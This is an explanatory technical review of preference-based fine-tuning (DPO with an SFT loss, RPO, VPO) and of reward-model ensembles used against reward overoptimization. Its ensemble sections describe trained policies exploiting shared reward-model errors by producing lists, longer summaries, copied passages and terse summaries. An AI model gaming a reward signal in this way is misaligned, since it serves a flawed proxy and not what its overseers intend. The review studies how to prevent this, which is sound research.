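3. Substitute this into the square bracket, which becomes β log Z(x) − r(x, y′). By the formula that DPO uses for its implicit reward, this equals −β log[ π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x) ].
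4. Drop the part that depends only on π₀, and write L(r) in terms of the policy, which gives the DPO loss.

The result is

RPO loss = DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y′ | x)

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. After the swap, the bracketed expression measures how much the best policy could outperform the baseline under a given reward function. Minimizing it favors reward functions under which this advantage is small, and the best policy for such a reward function gives the baseline's responses a high probability.

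The theory allows any baseline that the data cover, and Liu and colleagues used the preferred responses. DPO already computes their log probabilities, so adding the SFT loss takes almost no extra computation. For each pair, the DPO gradient raises log π(y⁺) and lowers log π(y⁻) with equal weight, and tuning β changes only the size of that weight. The SFT loss acts only on y⁺, so it also changes the direction of the update.

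### A single comparison with three responses

The example of conflicting labels in the first section showed that DPO can favor a response outside the data. Liu and colleagues give an example in which a single correct label is enough. There is no prompt, and the only comparison prefers a to b:

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | A DPO solution | RPO solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
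| a | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

Since a and b have equal reference probabilities, the DPO loss is log(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It is minimized whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is positive, so the remaining probability can go to c, which never appeared in the data. The DPO solution in the table has an average true reward of 0.5, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.675. RPO also maximizes log π(a), so its only solution is π(a) = 1, which has an average true reward of 1.

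The example shows a solution the DPO loss permits, but training might not reach it. It also makes RPO look better than it should, because plain supervised training on a would give the same answer. With a reward difference of 0.5, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 38% chance that the judge prefers b. If that happens, RPO would always answer b and earn 0.5, which is again below the reference policy, though still the most that any DPO solution earns with the reversed label. The SFT loss keeps the model from drifting toward c, but it makes the model imitate whichever response won, including one that won by luck.

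### What the guarantee assumes

For the original objective, before the swap, Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee. It assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that the true reward function belongs to the class under consideration. With η proportional to 1/√n and β equal to 1/√n, the shortfall against a comparator is, up to constants and with high probability,

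shortfall ≤ [ (1 + e^R)² · (K² + 1) · √(log(size of the reward class)) + KL(comparator ‖ π₀) ] / √n

K measures coverage. It is the largest possible ratio of a reward function's average error on the comparator's responses, measured against the baseline, to its typical error on the data. When both the baseline and the data come from the reference policy, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that K² is at most C(comparator). The bound therefore grows with the coverage coefficient itself, as χPO's does when β is set without knowing the coefficient. The SFT weight in the loss is ηβ, which the theory requires to shrink in proportion to 1/n as labels accumulate.

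This guarantee carries over to RPO only if the swap in step 1 leaves the answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues prove that it does if the class of reward functions is compact and satisfies a condition close to convexity. A class is convex if averaging any two of its members gives another member. Linear reward functions form a convex class because averaging two lists of weights gives another list of weights. Neural networks generally do not, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no single network of the same size can compute.

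Liu and colleagues mention that the class of functions that change no faster than some fixed rate also qualifies. This class is convex and very flexible, but it is enormous when the inputs have many dimensions. The guarantee contains the logarithm of the size of the class, and for a class this large the bound would no longer shrink as data accumulate. Enlarging a class until it is convex can therefore make it too large for the theorem to give a useful bound.

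Huang and colleagues prove that the missing condition matters. They use the four-response example from the previous section, in the case where neither rare response appears in the data. The two candidate reward functions differ only in which rare response is the good one, so they fit the labels equally well.

The SFT loss cannot break the tie. The safe response has the same probability under the policies derived from both candidates, and so does the filler. The two policies therefore have equal losses if the SFT responses are the preferred ones in the data and, by symmetry, if they come from the reference policy. An unlucky choice between the candidates then produces the same bad policy as plain DPO, whatever weight the SFT loss has.

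The original objective handles this case well. Because it considers both candidates for every policy, a policy that bets on one rare response scores badly under the candidate that makes that response the bad one. The best policy under this objective treats each rare response as worth 0.5, the average of the two candidates. With ten comparisons and β = 0.1, as in the previous section, the policies are:

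| Response | True reward | DPO + SFT loss, unlucky choice | Original pessimistic objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.830 |
| Good | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.083 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.937 | 0.083 |
| Filler | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.004 |
| Average true reward | | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The policy class in this example is not convex, because it does not contain the average of the two candidates, shown in the last column. If it did, RPO could choose that average, and the SFT loss would strongly and correctly favor it. The average's negative log probability on the reference policy's responses is 2.5, compared with 5.1 for either candidate.

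For any β up to 1/(2 log n), which is about 0.07 for 1,000 comparisons, the shortfall against the safe policy is at least 1/16 in the unlucky case. Poor coverage does not cause this shortfall, because the safe policy never gives a response more than twice its reference probability. A larger β does not fix the problem either, because the second prompt in the full proof then gives the same slow 1/log n rate as for plain DPO.

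This shows that DPO with an SFT loss has no general guarantee, but it tells us much less about any particular language model. The proof allows only two policies and resolves the tie in the worst way, whereas a large model can probably represent a compromise between two reward functions on a given prompt. Convexity is also sufficient for the swap but not always necessary. The result does not show that the SFT loss is useless, or that DPO works better without it. Huang and colleagues did not test DPO with an SFT loss in their own experiments.

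### The same idea with a sign that can flip

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar objective in the same month as RPO. Its method, VPO, fits the reward function by maximum likelihood and adds a term for its value, which is the score the best policy would achieve if that reward function were correct. With a fixed dataset, the term penalizes reward functions with a high value, which is pessimism. When developers can collect new labels during training, the term's sign is reversed to favor those reward functions, so that the model tries responses that might turn out to be good. Like DPO, VPO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

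In the offline case, this again leads to DPO plus an SFT loss. Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both settings that match the known rates for standard reinforcement learning. According to Huang and colleagues, the offline proof covers linear functions, which automatically satisfy the convexity condition. It therefore leaves the same gap for language models as the RPO proof.

An online algorithm that subtracts the SFT loss instead of adding it has a guarantee without any convexity condition. Huang and colleagues find this contrast with the offline case surprising. One possible explanation is the order of the optimization steps. An optimistic algorithm maximizes one quantity over both the reward function and the policy, so the order doesn't matter. A pessimistic algorithm maximizes over one and minimizes over the other, so the order can change the answer.

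### Falling probabilities and falling quality

During DPO training, the preferred responses often become less likely. Liu and colleagues saw this in their DPO runs and treated it as a symptom of overoptimization. When they added the SFT loss, the log probability of the preferred responses stayed clearly higher, as expected, because the SFT loss is the negative of that log probability. This confirms that the added loss has its intended effect during training, but it isn't evidence that the model's answers improved.

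A preferred response can become less likely even when training works perfectly. For example, suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, each has a reference probability of one third, and a labeler prefers the middle response to the worst one. With a correct reward function and β = 0.1, the ideal policy lowers the middle response's probability from 33% to 0.7%, because it gives almost all the probability to the best response. A preferred response has only beaten one other response, and there may be better responses than either.

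Liu and colleagues argue that the probabilities are still informative because they add up to one, so an overestimated reward for a poor response must take probability away from good ones. This is correct, but an accurate high reward for an excellent response also takes probability away from other good responses. To tell the two cases apart, one has to find out which responses gained probability and judge their quality.

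Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) studied the decline more closely in *Rethinking DPO*. They point out that the DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so training can reduce it by making the rejected response extremely rare. The derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability contains the factor 1/π(y⁻ | x), which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Their analysis explains why the loss can decrease even while π(y⁺ | x) falls. It doesn't fully explain why training lowers π(y⁺ | x), since the gradient pushes the two log probabilities apart with equal weight.

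In one experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions and AI-labeled responses. Under DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell, the rejected one faster, so the model was moving probability to responses outside the data. When an SFT loss with weight 1 was added, the probability of the preferred responses rose toward 100% and that of the rejected responses fell toward zero.

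The SFT loss did not keep the model close to the reference policy. Cho and colleagues report a KL distance of 372 for DPO and 347 with the SFT loss added. When asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the model trained with both losses produced a long string of meaningless fractions. One answer proves little, and 100 epochs on so little data is an extreme setting that encourages memorization. Still, the model broke down in this case even though the preferred responses had become much more likely.

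The gradient helps explain this. The total upward push on log π(y⁺ | x) is

β · σ(−implicit reward difference) + α

where α is the SFT weight. The first part comes from DPO and is never larger than β. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, which are common settings according to Cho and colleagues, the SFT part is at least ten times as large. As the model learns to separate a pair, the DPO part fades while the SFT part stays constant, and training turns into ordinary supervised learning on the preferred responses. In their analysis of a single pair, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, and a weight of 10 pulled the policy far from the reference.

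Supervised loss weights are hard to compare across studies because some apply to the total log probability of a response and others to the average per token. For a response of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.005 on the total equals a weight of 1 on the average.

### The RPO experiments

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters, following the recipes for two public Zephyr chat models. One started from Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The other started from Gemma 7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 preference examples. The SFT weight η was 0.005 for both models, and all other settings were the same for DPO and RPO. They chose η using held-out data, while DPO ran with the recommended settings.

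In the first evaluation, GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 200 held-out prompts, and 150 judgments per model remained after unusable ones were discarded. Counting ties as half a win, RPO's win rate against DPO was 56% with the Mistral model and 54% with the Gemma model. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is at most √(0.25/150), or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% intervals are about 48 to 64% for Mistral and 46 to 62% for Gemma. Both include 50%. Pooling the two gives 55% with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is suggestive but short of the usual standard for significance.

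The team also used two public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a preview version of GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to its own on 805 questions. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reference | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
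| Mistral, released Zephyr (DPO) | 7.20 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Mistral, DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Mistral, RPO | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Gemma, reference | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
| Gemma, released Zephyr (DPO) | 7.72 | 14.78 | 12.14 |
| Gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Gemma, RPO | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

RPO scores higher than DPO in every column, but on AlpacaEval the Gemma gain is only 0.15 points. The Mistral gain there is 3.7 points before the length correction and 2.1 after it, so part of the gain probably comes from longer answers. With 805 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points. Direct comparisons between the two methods give similar results. On the MT-Bench questions, the Mistral RPO model had a 57.8% win rate against DPO, about two standard errors above 50%. On AlpacaEval, the Gemma RPO model had a 52.0% win rate, about one standard error above.

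These errors cover only the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues list a single random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The released Zephyr model, also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, gives some idea of that variation. The team's own DPO run beat it by 8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval. That difference between two versions of DPO is nearly four times the gain from adding the SFT loss.

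The benchmark prompts differ from the training prompts, and Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case. The bound grows with the largest ratio of a prompt's frequency in the test to its frequency in training. To check that this ratio is reasonable, they reduced the prompts' embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to two and plotted them. The training prompts covered the benchmark prompts in the plots, but the two sets could still differ greatly in ways that two dimensions don't show.

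The clearest gains came from a further experiment on the Gemma model, which averaged the SFT loss over tokens and gave it a weight of 0.2. RPO scored 49.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while DPO scored 45.3%. On the easy part of ARC, a science quiz, RPO scored 79.1% and DPO 75.7%. Both differences are more than two standard errors. The two methods scored about the same on the harder part of ARC and on a standard set of Python problems, and RPO scored 2.4 points higher on a stricter version of the Python problems.

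This kind of improvement could have a cause other than reduced overoptimization. UltraFeedback's responses came from other language models, some much stronger than the one being trained, so an SFT loss on the preferred responses also teaches the model to imitate better answers. Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses before running plain DPO would have been a useful control. The DPO runs also did not show the decline in quality that RPO is meant to prevent. DPO beat its reference model in 77% and 67% of the comparisons, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

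### An independent test

Cho and colleagues came close to running that control. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the preferred responses, then compared several forms of DPO. For instruction following they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on IFEval, which has 541 items with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For math they trained on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems, and tested on GSM8K. The table gives scores in percent:

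| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + SFT loss | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The SFT loss raised IFEval scores by 0.7 and 0.8 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.5 points. The standard error of a score is between 1.5 and 2 points on IFEval, which has 541 items, and about 1.2 points on GSM8K, so none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. The GSM8K result also does not confirm the 4.6-point gain that Liu and colleagues saw with a larger model and different training data.

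The other two methods address the falling probability of preferred responses more directly. DPOP adds a penalty only when a preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. BDPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities. This limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected response less likely, because the mixture cannot drop below a fixed share of the reference probability. For a single pair and an equal mixture, Cho and colleagues prove that the preferred response keeps at least half its original probability if the loss never rises during training.

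BDPO scored highest in all three columns, and DPOP beat the SFT loss in both tests of the small model but not in the test of the larger one. This ranking is tentative because Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once and had an interest in their own method's success. However, they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each method, which gave DPO a fairer chance than a single fixed setting would have.

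Selecting the best number of epochs for every method also limits what the test can show about overoptimization, because it hides the kind of later decline that the SFT loss is supposed to prevent. The experiment that exposed the difference between χPO and DPO used a weak penalty and up to four epochs, and reported the final models whether or not they had deteriorated. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues measured answer quality for DPO with an SFT loss under those conditions.

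## Does lowering uncertain rewards stop overoptimization in RLHF?

Lowering uncertain rewards reduces overoptimization in RLHF but does not reliably stop it. The usual method is to train several reward models and lower the reward of responses on which they disagree. In tests from 2023 and 2024, with policies of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, this worked well against errors that only some of the reward models made. It did not help with errors that all of them made, and policies learned to exploit several of those during training. The theoretical guarantees require a penalty at least as large as the reward model's error, and nobody has proved that any of the practical penalties meets this condition for a real language model.

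### A lower bound instead of an estimate

These methods keep both steps of RLHF and change only the reward that the policy learns to maximize. Instead of the estimate r̂, they use a lower confidence bound:

r̂(x, y) − U(x, y)

Here U measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose U is at least as large as the error of r̂ for every response. The argument for pessimism in the first section then gives

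shortfall ≤ 2 × average of U over the comparator's responses

The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for the comparator may already be too low by U before the method subtracts another U. The bound is the main theorem of *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* in the special case of one response per prompt. Most of the methods below derive from it.

KL and chi-squared penalties can be seen as a cruder way to penalize uncertainty. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) compares algorithms that penalize uncertainty with algorithms that keep the policy close to the data, and treats the second family as a special case of the first. A distance penalty discourages responses that are rare under the reference policy even when their rewards can be estimated well, as with response D in Zhu and colleagues' example, which never appeared in the data.

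Keeping the policy close to the reference policy can also fail to prevent overoptimization. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single sample of a poor response can lead DPO, IPO and χPO to a very bad policy, even when the data cover the good responses well. χPO's guarantee requires a suitable β and several other conditions, so it does not rule out every such case.

U is hard to find for a neural network, where Zhu and colleagues' linear theory does not apply. The most common substitute is disagreement among several reward models.

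### Five scores for two responses

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, brought this substitute to language models. They trained an ensemble of K reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_K of a response:

Mean: average of the rᵢ

Worst case: minimum of the rᵢ

Variance-penalized: average of the rᵢ − λ · variance of the rᵢ

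The mean isn't pessimistic, because one large overestimate still raises it. The minimum needs no tuning and avoids overestimation as long as at least one member does. The third rule sits between them, with λ setting the degree of pessimism. The rules can disagree about which of two responses is better:

| | Divisive response | Steady response |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 0.5 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0 |
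| Mean | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Mean − 1 × variance | 1.50 | 1.78 |

The divisive response ranks first under the mean and under a variance penalty with λ below about 0.71, while the steady one ranks first under the minimum and under a stronger penalty. The right choice depends on whether the one low score reflects a real flaw in the response or an error in that reward model, and the scores alone don't show which.

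Taking the minimum also requires the reward models' scores to share a zero point. Bradley-Terry preference labels don't determine one, because they depend only on differences between rewards. If one model's scores were all 10 points higher than the others', it would never supply the minimum, so its low ratings would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores toward the same zero.

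Coste and colleagues took the variance penalty from offline reinforcement learning, where algorithms penalize disagreement among learned models of an environment. But their penalty isn't guaranteed to meet the condition on U, because the members' disagreement can be smaller than their error. The bound above therefore doesn't apply.

### Ensembles against a gold reward

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members. Because human annotators often disagree, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

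The Best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL distance of about 8.4. The ensembles of 44-million-parameter models ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than single models on clean labels and about 75% higher on noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalizing their variance led to no overoptimization. Taking the mean led to slight overoptimization on noisy labels, but the final responses still beat those of single reward models on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Most of the gain in Best-of-N therefore came from using five models rather than from pessimism.

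PPO gave a different picture. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. With a small KL penalty of 0.01 they did prevent it, at no noticeable cost in gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which is 20 times larger, and it ended with a clearly lower gold reward. The table gives win rates against single reward models in percent, judged by the gold reward, with noisy labels and standard deviations across the five single models:

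| Reward model size | Best-of-N, mean | Best-of-N, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7 ± 1.4 | 61.3 ± 1.4 | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 73.8 ± 0.8 | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

Adding the variance penalty to the mean objective gains 7 or 8 points under PPO, compared with 1.5 to 4 points under Best-of-N. This makes sense because Best-of-N can only pick among responses that the starting model produces, while PPO can move the policy to responses that the starting model would almost never produce. When PPO maximized only the mean on noisy labels, it moved toward responses on which the reward models disagreed, and the variance among their rewards grew about 2.5-fold. With the penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

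In the same experiments, ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. A reward model's validation loss did not predict whether it would lead to overoptimization. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss did not cause it, while others with lower losses did. Choosing the reward model that is most accurate on held-out comparisons may therefore give no protection.

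The abstract claims that pessimistic ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization in Best-of-N, and the data support that for this setup. But the setup suits ensembles because its label errors are random flips, which separately trained models can fit differently. Human labelers also have consistent biases, such as preferring long answers, and every model in an ensemble can learn those.

### Human labels and separate pretraining

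Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preferences and also studied what makes the members differ. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model family, at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, giving 25 per size for each task. A "finetune ensemble" has five members from one pretrained copy, and a "pretrain ensemble" has one member from each of the five copies. Developers normally have only one pretrained model of a given kind, so nearly all ensembles are finetune ensembles.

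The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, accuracy was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But their choices among new responses often differed. When choosing the best of 16 summaries, two models that started from the same pretrained copy picked the same one 57% of the time, and two from different copies did so 40% of the time.

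When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winners 2.21 higher than random summaries. Other models from the same pretrained copy scored the winners 1.96 higher, or 89% of that gain, and models from different copies scored them 1.68 higher, or 76%. So models with the same pretraining share some of their overestimates, and models with different pretraining share fewer, though they may still share other errors.

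The main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. For Best-of-64 on TL;DR, win rates against the starting model were 85.3% with single reward models, 87.3% with the mean of the finetune ensemble and 90.0% with the mean of the pretrain ensemble. Pessimism did not improve these results. With the pretrain ensemble, subtracting one standard deviation gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. The pessimistic rules were slightly ahead only with the smallest reward models.

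The team also ran PPO with several KL weights. The table gives the judge's average reward on TL;DR for the smallest and largest reward models, with a weak and a very weak KL penalty:

| Reward used in training | 220M, KL weight 0.03 | 220M, KL weight 0.01 | 3B, KL weight 0.03 | 3B, KL weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 | −1.78 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | −0.46 | −1.31 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
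| Finetune ensemble, mean − standard deviation | −0.39 | −1.19 | 1.76 | 2.17 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | −0.34 | −0.82 | 2.00 | 2.37 |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean − standard deviation | −0.25 | −0.96 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

Weakening the KL penalty made every policy worse with the smallest reward models, including the policies trained on a pessimistic reward. With the largest, no policy got worse, and all the ensembles beat the single model. Here too, the ensemble mean did about as well as the pessimistic rule, or better. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, by contrast, the variance penalty was clearly better than the mean. The labels may explain the difference, since Coste and colleagues added random noise to theirs, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments.

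These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work. The main judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a large general-purpose model that had not seen this data. PaLM 2 also ranked ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more cases in which further training lowered the win rate.

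### Errors that every member makes

To find out what remained, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting model and the preference data. They found five, and the ensembles prevented none of them:

- In the assistant task, about 8% of the responses in the data were lists, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them. After training, about half of the ensemble policy's responses were lists.
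- On TL;DR, summaries became twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. The data showed only a slight preference for length and copying.
- In a third task, which rewarded summaries for agreeing with the source text, summaries became very short and left out most numbers. A summary that says little contains few errors.

A simple model explains why the rules fail here. Write each member's score as

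rᵢ = true reward + shared error + individual errorᵢ

Averaging five members shrinks the individual errors by a factor of about √5 but leaves the shared error unchanged. The variance reflects only the individual errors. Suppose the shared error for a long summary is 2 and the individual errors are typically 0.3. The variance is then about 0.09, so a penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts less than 0.05 from a score that is too high by 2. Taking the minimum score does little better. If all five reward models had given the divisive response in the earlier example a score of 3.0, every rule would have chosen it, however bad it was.

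Agreement among reward models with a common origin is weak evidence of accuracy, because they learn from the same labels and pick up the same biases. They usually also start from the same pretrained model, so they represent text in much the same way and generalize to new responses in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data. PPO moves the policy toward responses far from that data, so in terms of the theory, U is smallest relative to the error where the guarantee most depends on it.

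Pretraining the reward models separately removes one source of shared error, which is consistent with its better results. But it takes far more compute than fine-tuning, and the labels remain a shared source of error.

### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, for example the five scores with equal weight. An imagined adversary may replace p with a worse distribution q, but pays a KL cost for doing so. The pessimistic reward is the outcome of the adversary's best choice:

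minimum over q of { average reward under q + β · KL(q ‖ p) } = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

A large β heavily penalizes changes to p, so the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, so the formula approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β).

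In the example above, the divisive response still has the higher value at β = 1 (1.83, compared with 1.79 for the steady response). At β = 0.5, the steady response has the higher value (1.78, compared with 1.29).

Hahami and colleagues propose setting this β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, so that developers don't have to tune λ. They say that the two need not be equal and that they tie them for simplicity. The simplification seems to matter. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value of 0.5 that worked for them. The divisive response would then get a reward of 2.5 − 50, or −47.5, although no reward model scored it below 0.5. The exact formula gives 0.52, close to the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note that the normal approximation is too pessimistic at small β. They still recommend it as the default for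 small ensembles, which cannot estimate anything finer. With five members, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

The derivation explains what each rule assumes, but it doesn't protect against errors that all ensemble members share. The adversary's KL penalty becomes infinite if it puts any probability on a reward that no member gave, so a unanimous mistake goes uncorrected. Hahami and colleagues say the result can only be as informative as the distribution p. Their argument comes from robust optimization, and they give neither a bound on the shortfall nor supporting experiments.

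### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models takes five times the memory during PPO. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reduced this cost with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model and trains only small added matrices. Their five members have the same frozen model in common and differ only in these matrices, about 1% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. Members this similar tend to agree too much, so the training loss also rewards differences between their matrices. PPO then maximizes

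mean score − β₂ · ( standard deviation of the scores − its running average )

with a KL penalty alongside.

Zhai and colleagues derive their penalty from the idea that the policy should stay close to the source of the training data, not from the lower-confidence-bound theorem. That source may include other models and people, and nobody can compute its distribution, so they use the supervised fine-tuned model for one part of the penalty and disagreement among the ensemble members for another. The motivation is reasonable, but the derivation involves several approximations and ends without a guarantee.

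Zhai and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR with a policy of 1.3 billion parameters, reward models of about 350 million and a gold model of 6 billion. PPO clearly overoptimized when it maximized the mean of the LoRA ensemble, and the uncertainty penalty removed this overoptimization in an average over four seeds. This agrees with what Coste and colleagues found for PPO. In a second test, on dialogue data from Anthropic, the policy and the reward model each had 7 billion parameters, and the penalized policy again reached a higher gold reward than ordinary RLHF. The gold model in this test had only 3 billion parameters. Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data, but it is a less convincing stand-in for true quality than a model much larger than the proxy.

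There is little direct evidence that the ensemble is more uncertain when it is wrong. On the dialogue data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 68.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71.0% with the LoRA ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term added. Calibration error, which is near zero when predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are right, fell only from 0.515 to 0.485. For comparison, under the usual definition, a model that gave every comparison a 50% probability and was right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.2. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty can be too conservative about good responses that differ only slightly from the data.

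Another design uses even fewer computing resources by giving one reward model several output layers, or heads. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three such heads with three full reward models, using a policy and proxies of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. Both ensembles reached similar gold rewards and avoided the decline that ordinary PPO showed. Heads may be less effective than LoRA ensembles, which outperformed linear heads in a comparison cited by *UMM-RM* (2025). Heads on one network also share nearly all of its representation, so they are the ensemble members most likely to make the same errors.

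### Distance from the data instead of disagreement

Another approach uses a single reward model and measures how unfamiliar a response is. The last layer of a reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e(x, y), called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty as

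U(x, y) = b · √( e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y) )

The matrix M is the sum of e·eᵀ over all responses in the preference data, plus a small constant on the diagonal. It measures how much data there is in each direction of the embedding space. If 100 training responses share the same embedding of length 1, a new response with that embedding has an uncertainty of about b/10. With only one such training response, the uncertainty is about b. M has to be inverted only once, so this takes far less compute than running an ensemble.

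The method descends from Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic maximum likelihood, with the last layer in the role of the known features. As in that algorithm, Zhang and colleagues score a policy by its average reward under the worst set of weights in a region around the estimate. They compare this average with the average for a set of acceptable reference responses, such as the starting model's own. The worst case then has an exact solution, and the policy maximizes

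average r̂ of the policy − average r̂ of the reference responses − b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g ) − KL penalty

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this objective is less pessimistic than subtracting U from each response's reward. Suppose half of a policy's responses have an embedding of +1 in a poorly tested direction and the other half have −1. Subtracting U lowers the reward of every response. But the unknown weight in that direction raises the reward of one half by as much as it lowers the reward of the other, so it doesn't make the policy's average reward uncertain. This objective penalizes the average embedding, which is zero in that direction, so the penalty there is zero too.

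To connect U with the real error of a neural network, Zhang and colleagues assume that the network is infinitely wide, which makes it behave like a linear model with fixed features. Even then, their bound includes an extra constant, which they drop because it is the same for every response. Eisenstein and colleagues add that such a region covers only the uncertainty from having few comparisons, not the possibility that the pretrained representation is misleading.

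There is another difference from Zhu and colleagues' theory. Labels reveal only differences between two responses, but M counts the responses one by one. In Zhu and colleagues' example of four responses, suppose there are 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of B with C. With b = 1, the uncertainties are:

| Response | Using single responses (M) | Using differences between compared responses |
|---|---|---|
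| A | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.03 |

By the first measure, the rewards of A and B seem well known because both responses appear often. The second measure accounts for their common level being set by only one label, and it correctly ranks D as the safest choice. The bound of Zhang and colleagues can still hold here, but only if b is so large that every response looks uncertain. The problem is smaller in real data, which contain many kinds of comparison, but it could still arise for a feature that both responses share in nearly every pair, such as the style of the model that wrote them.

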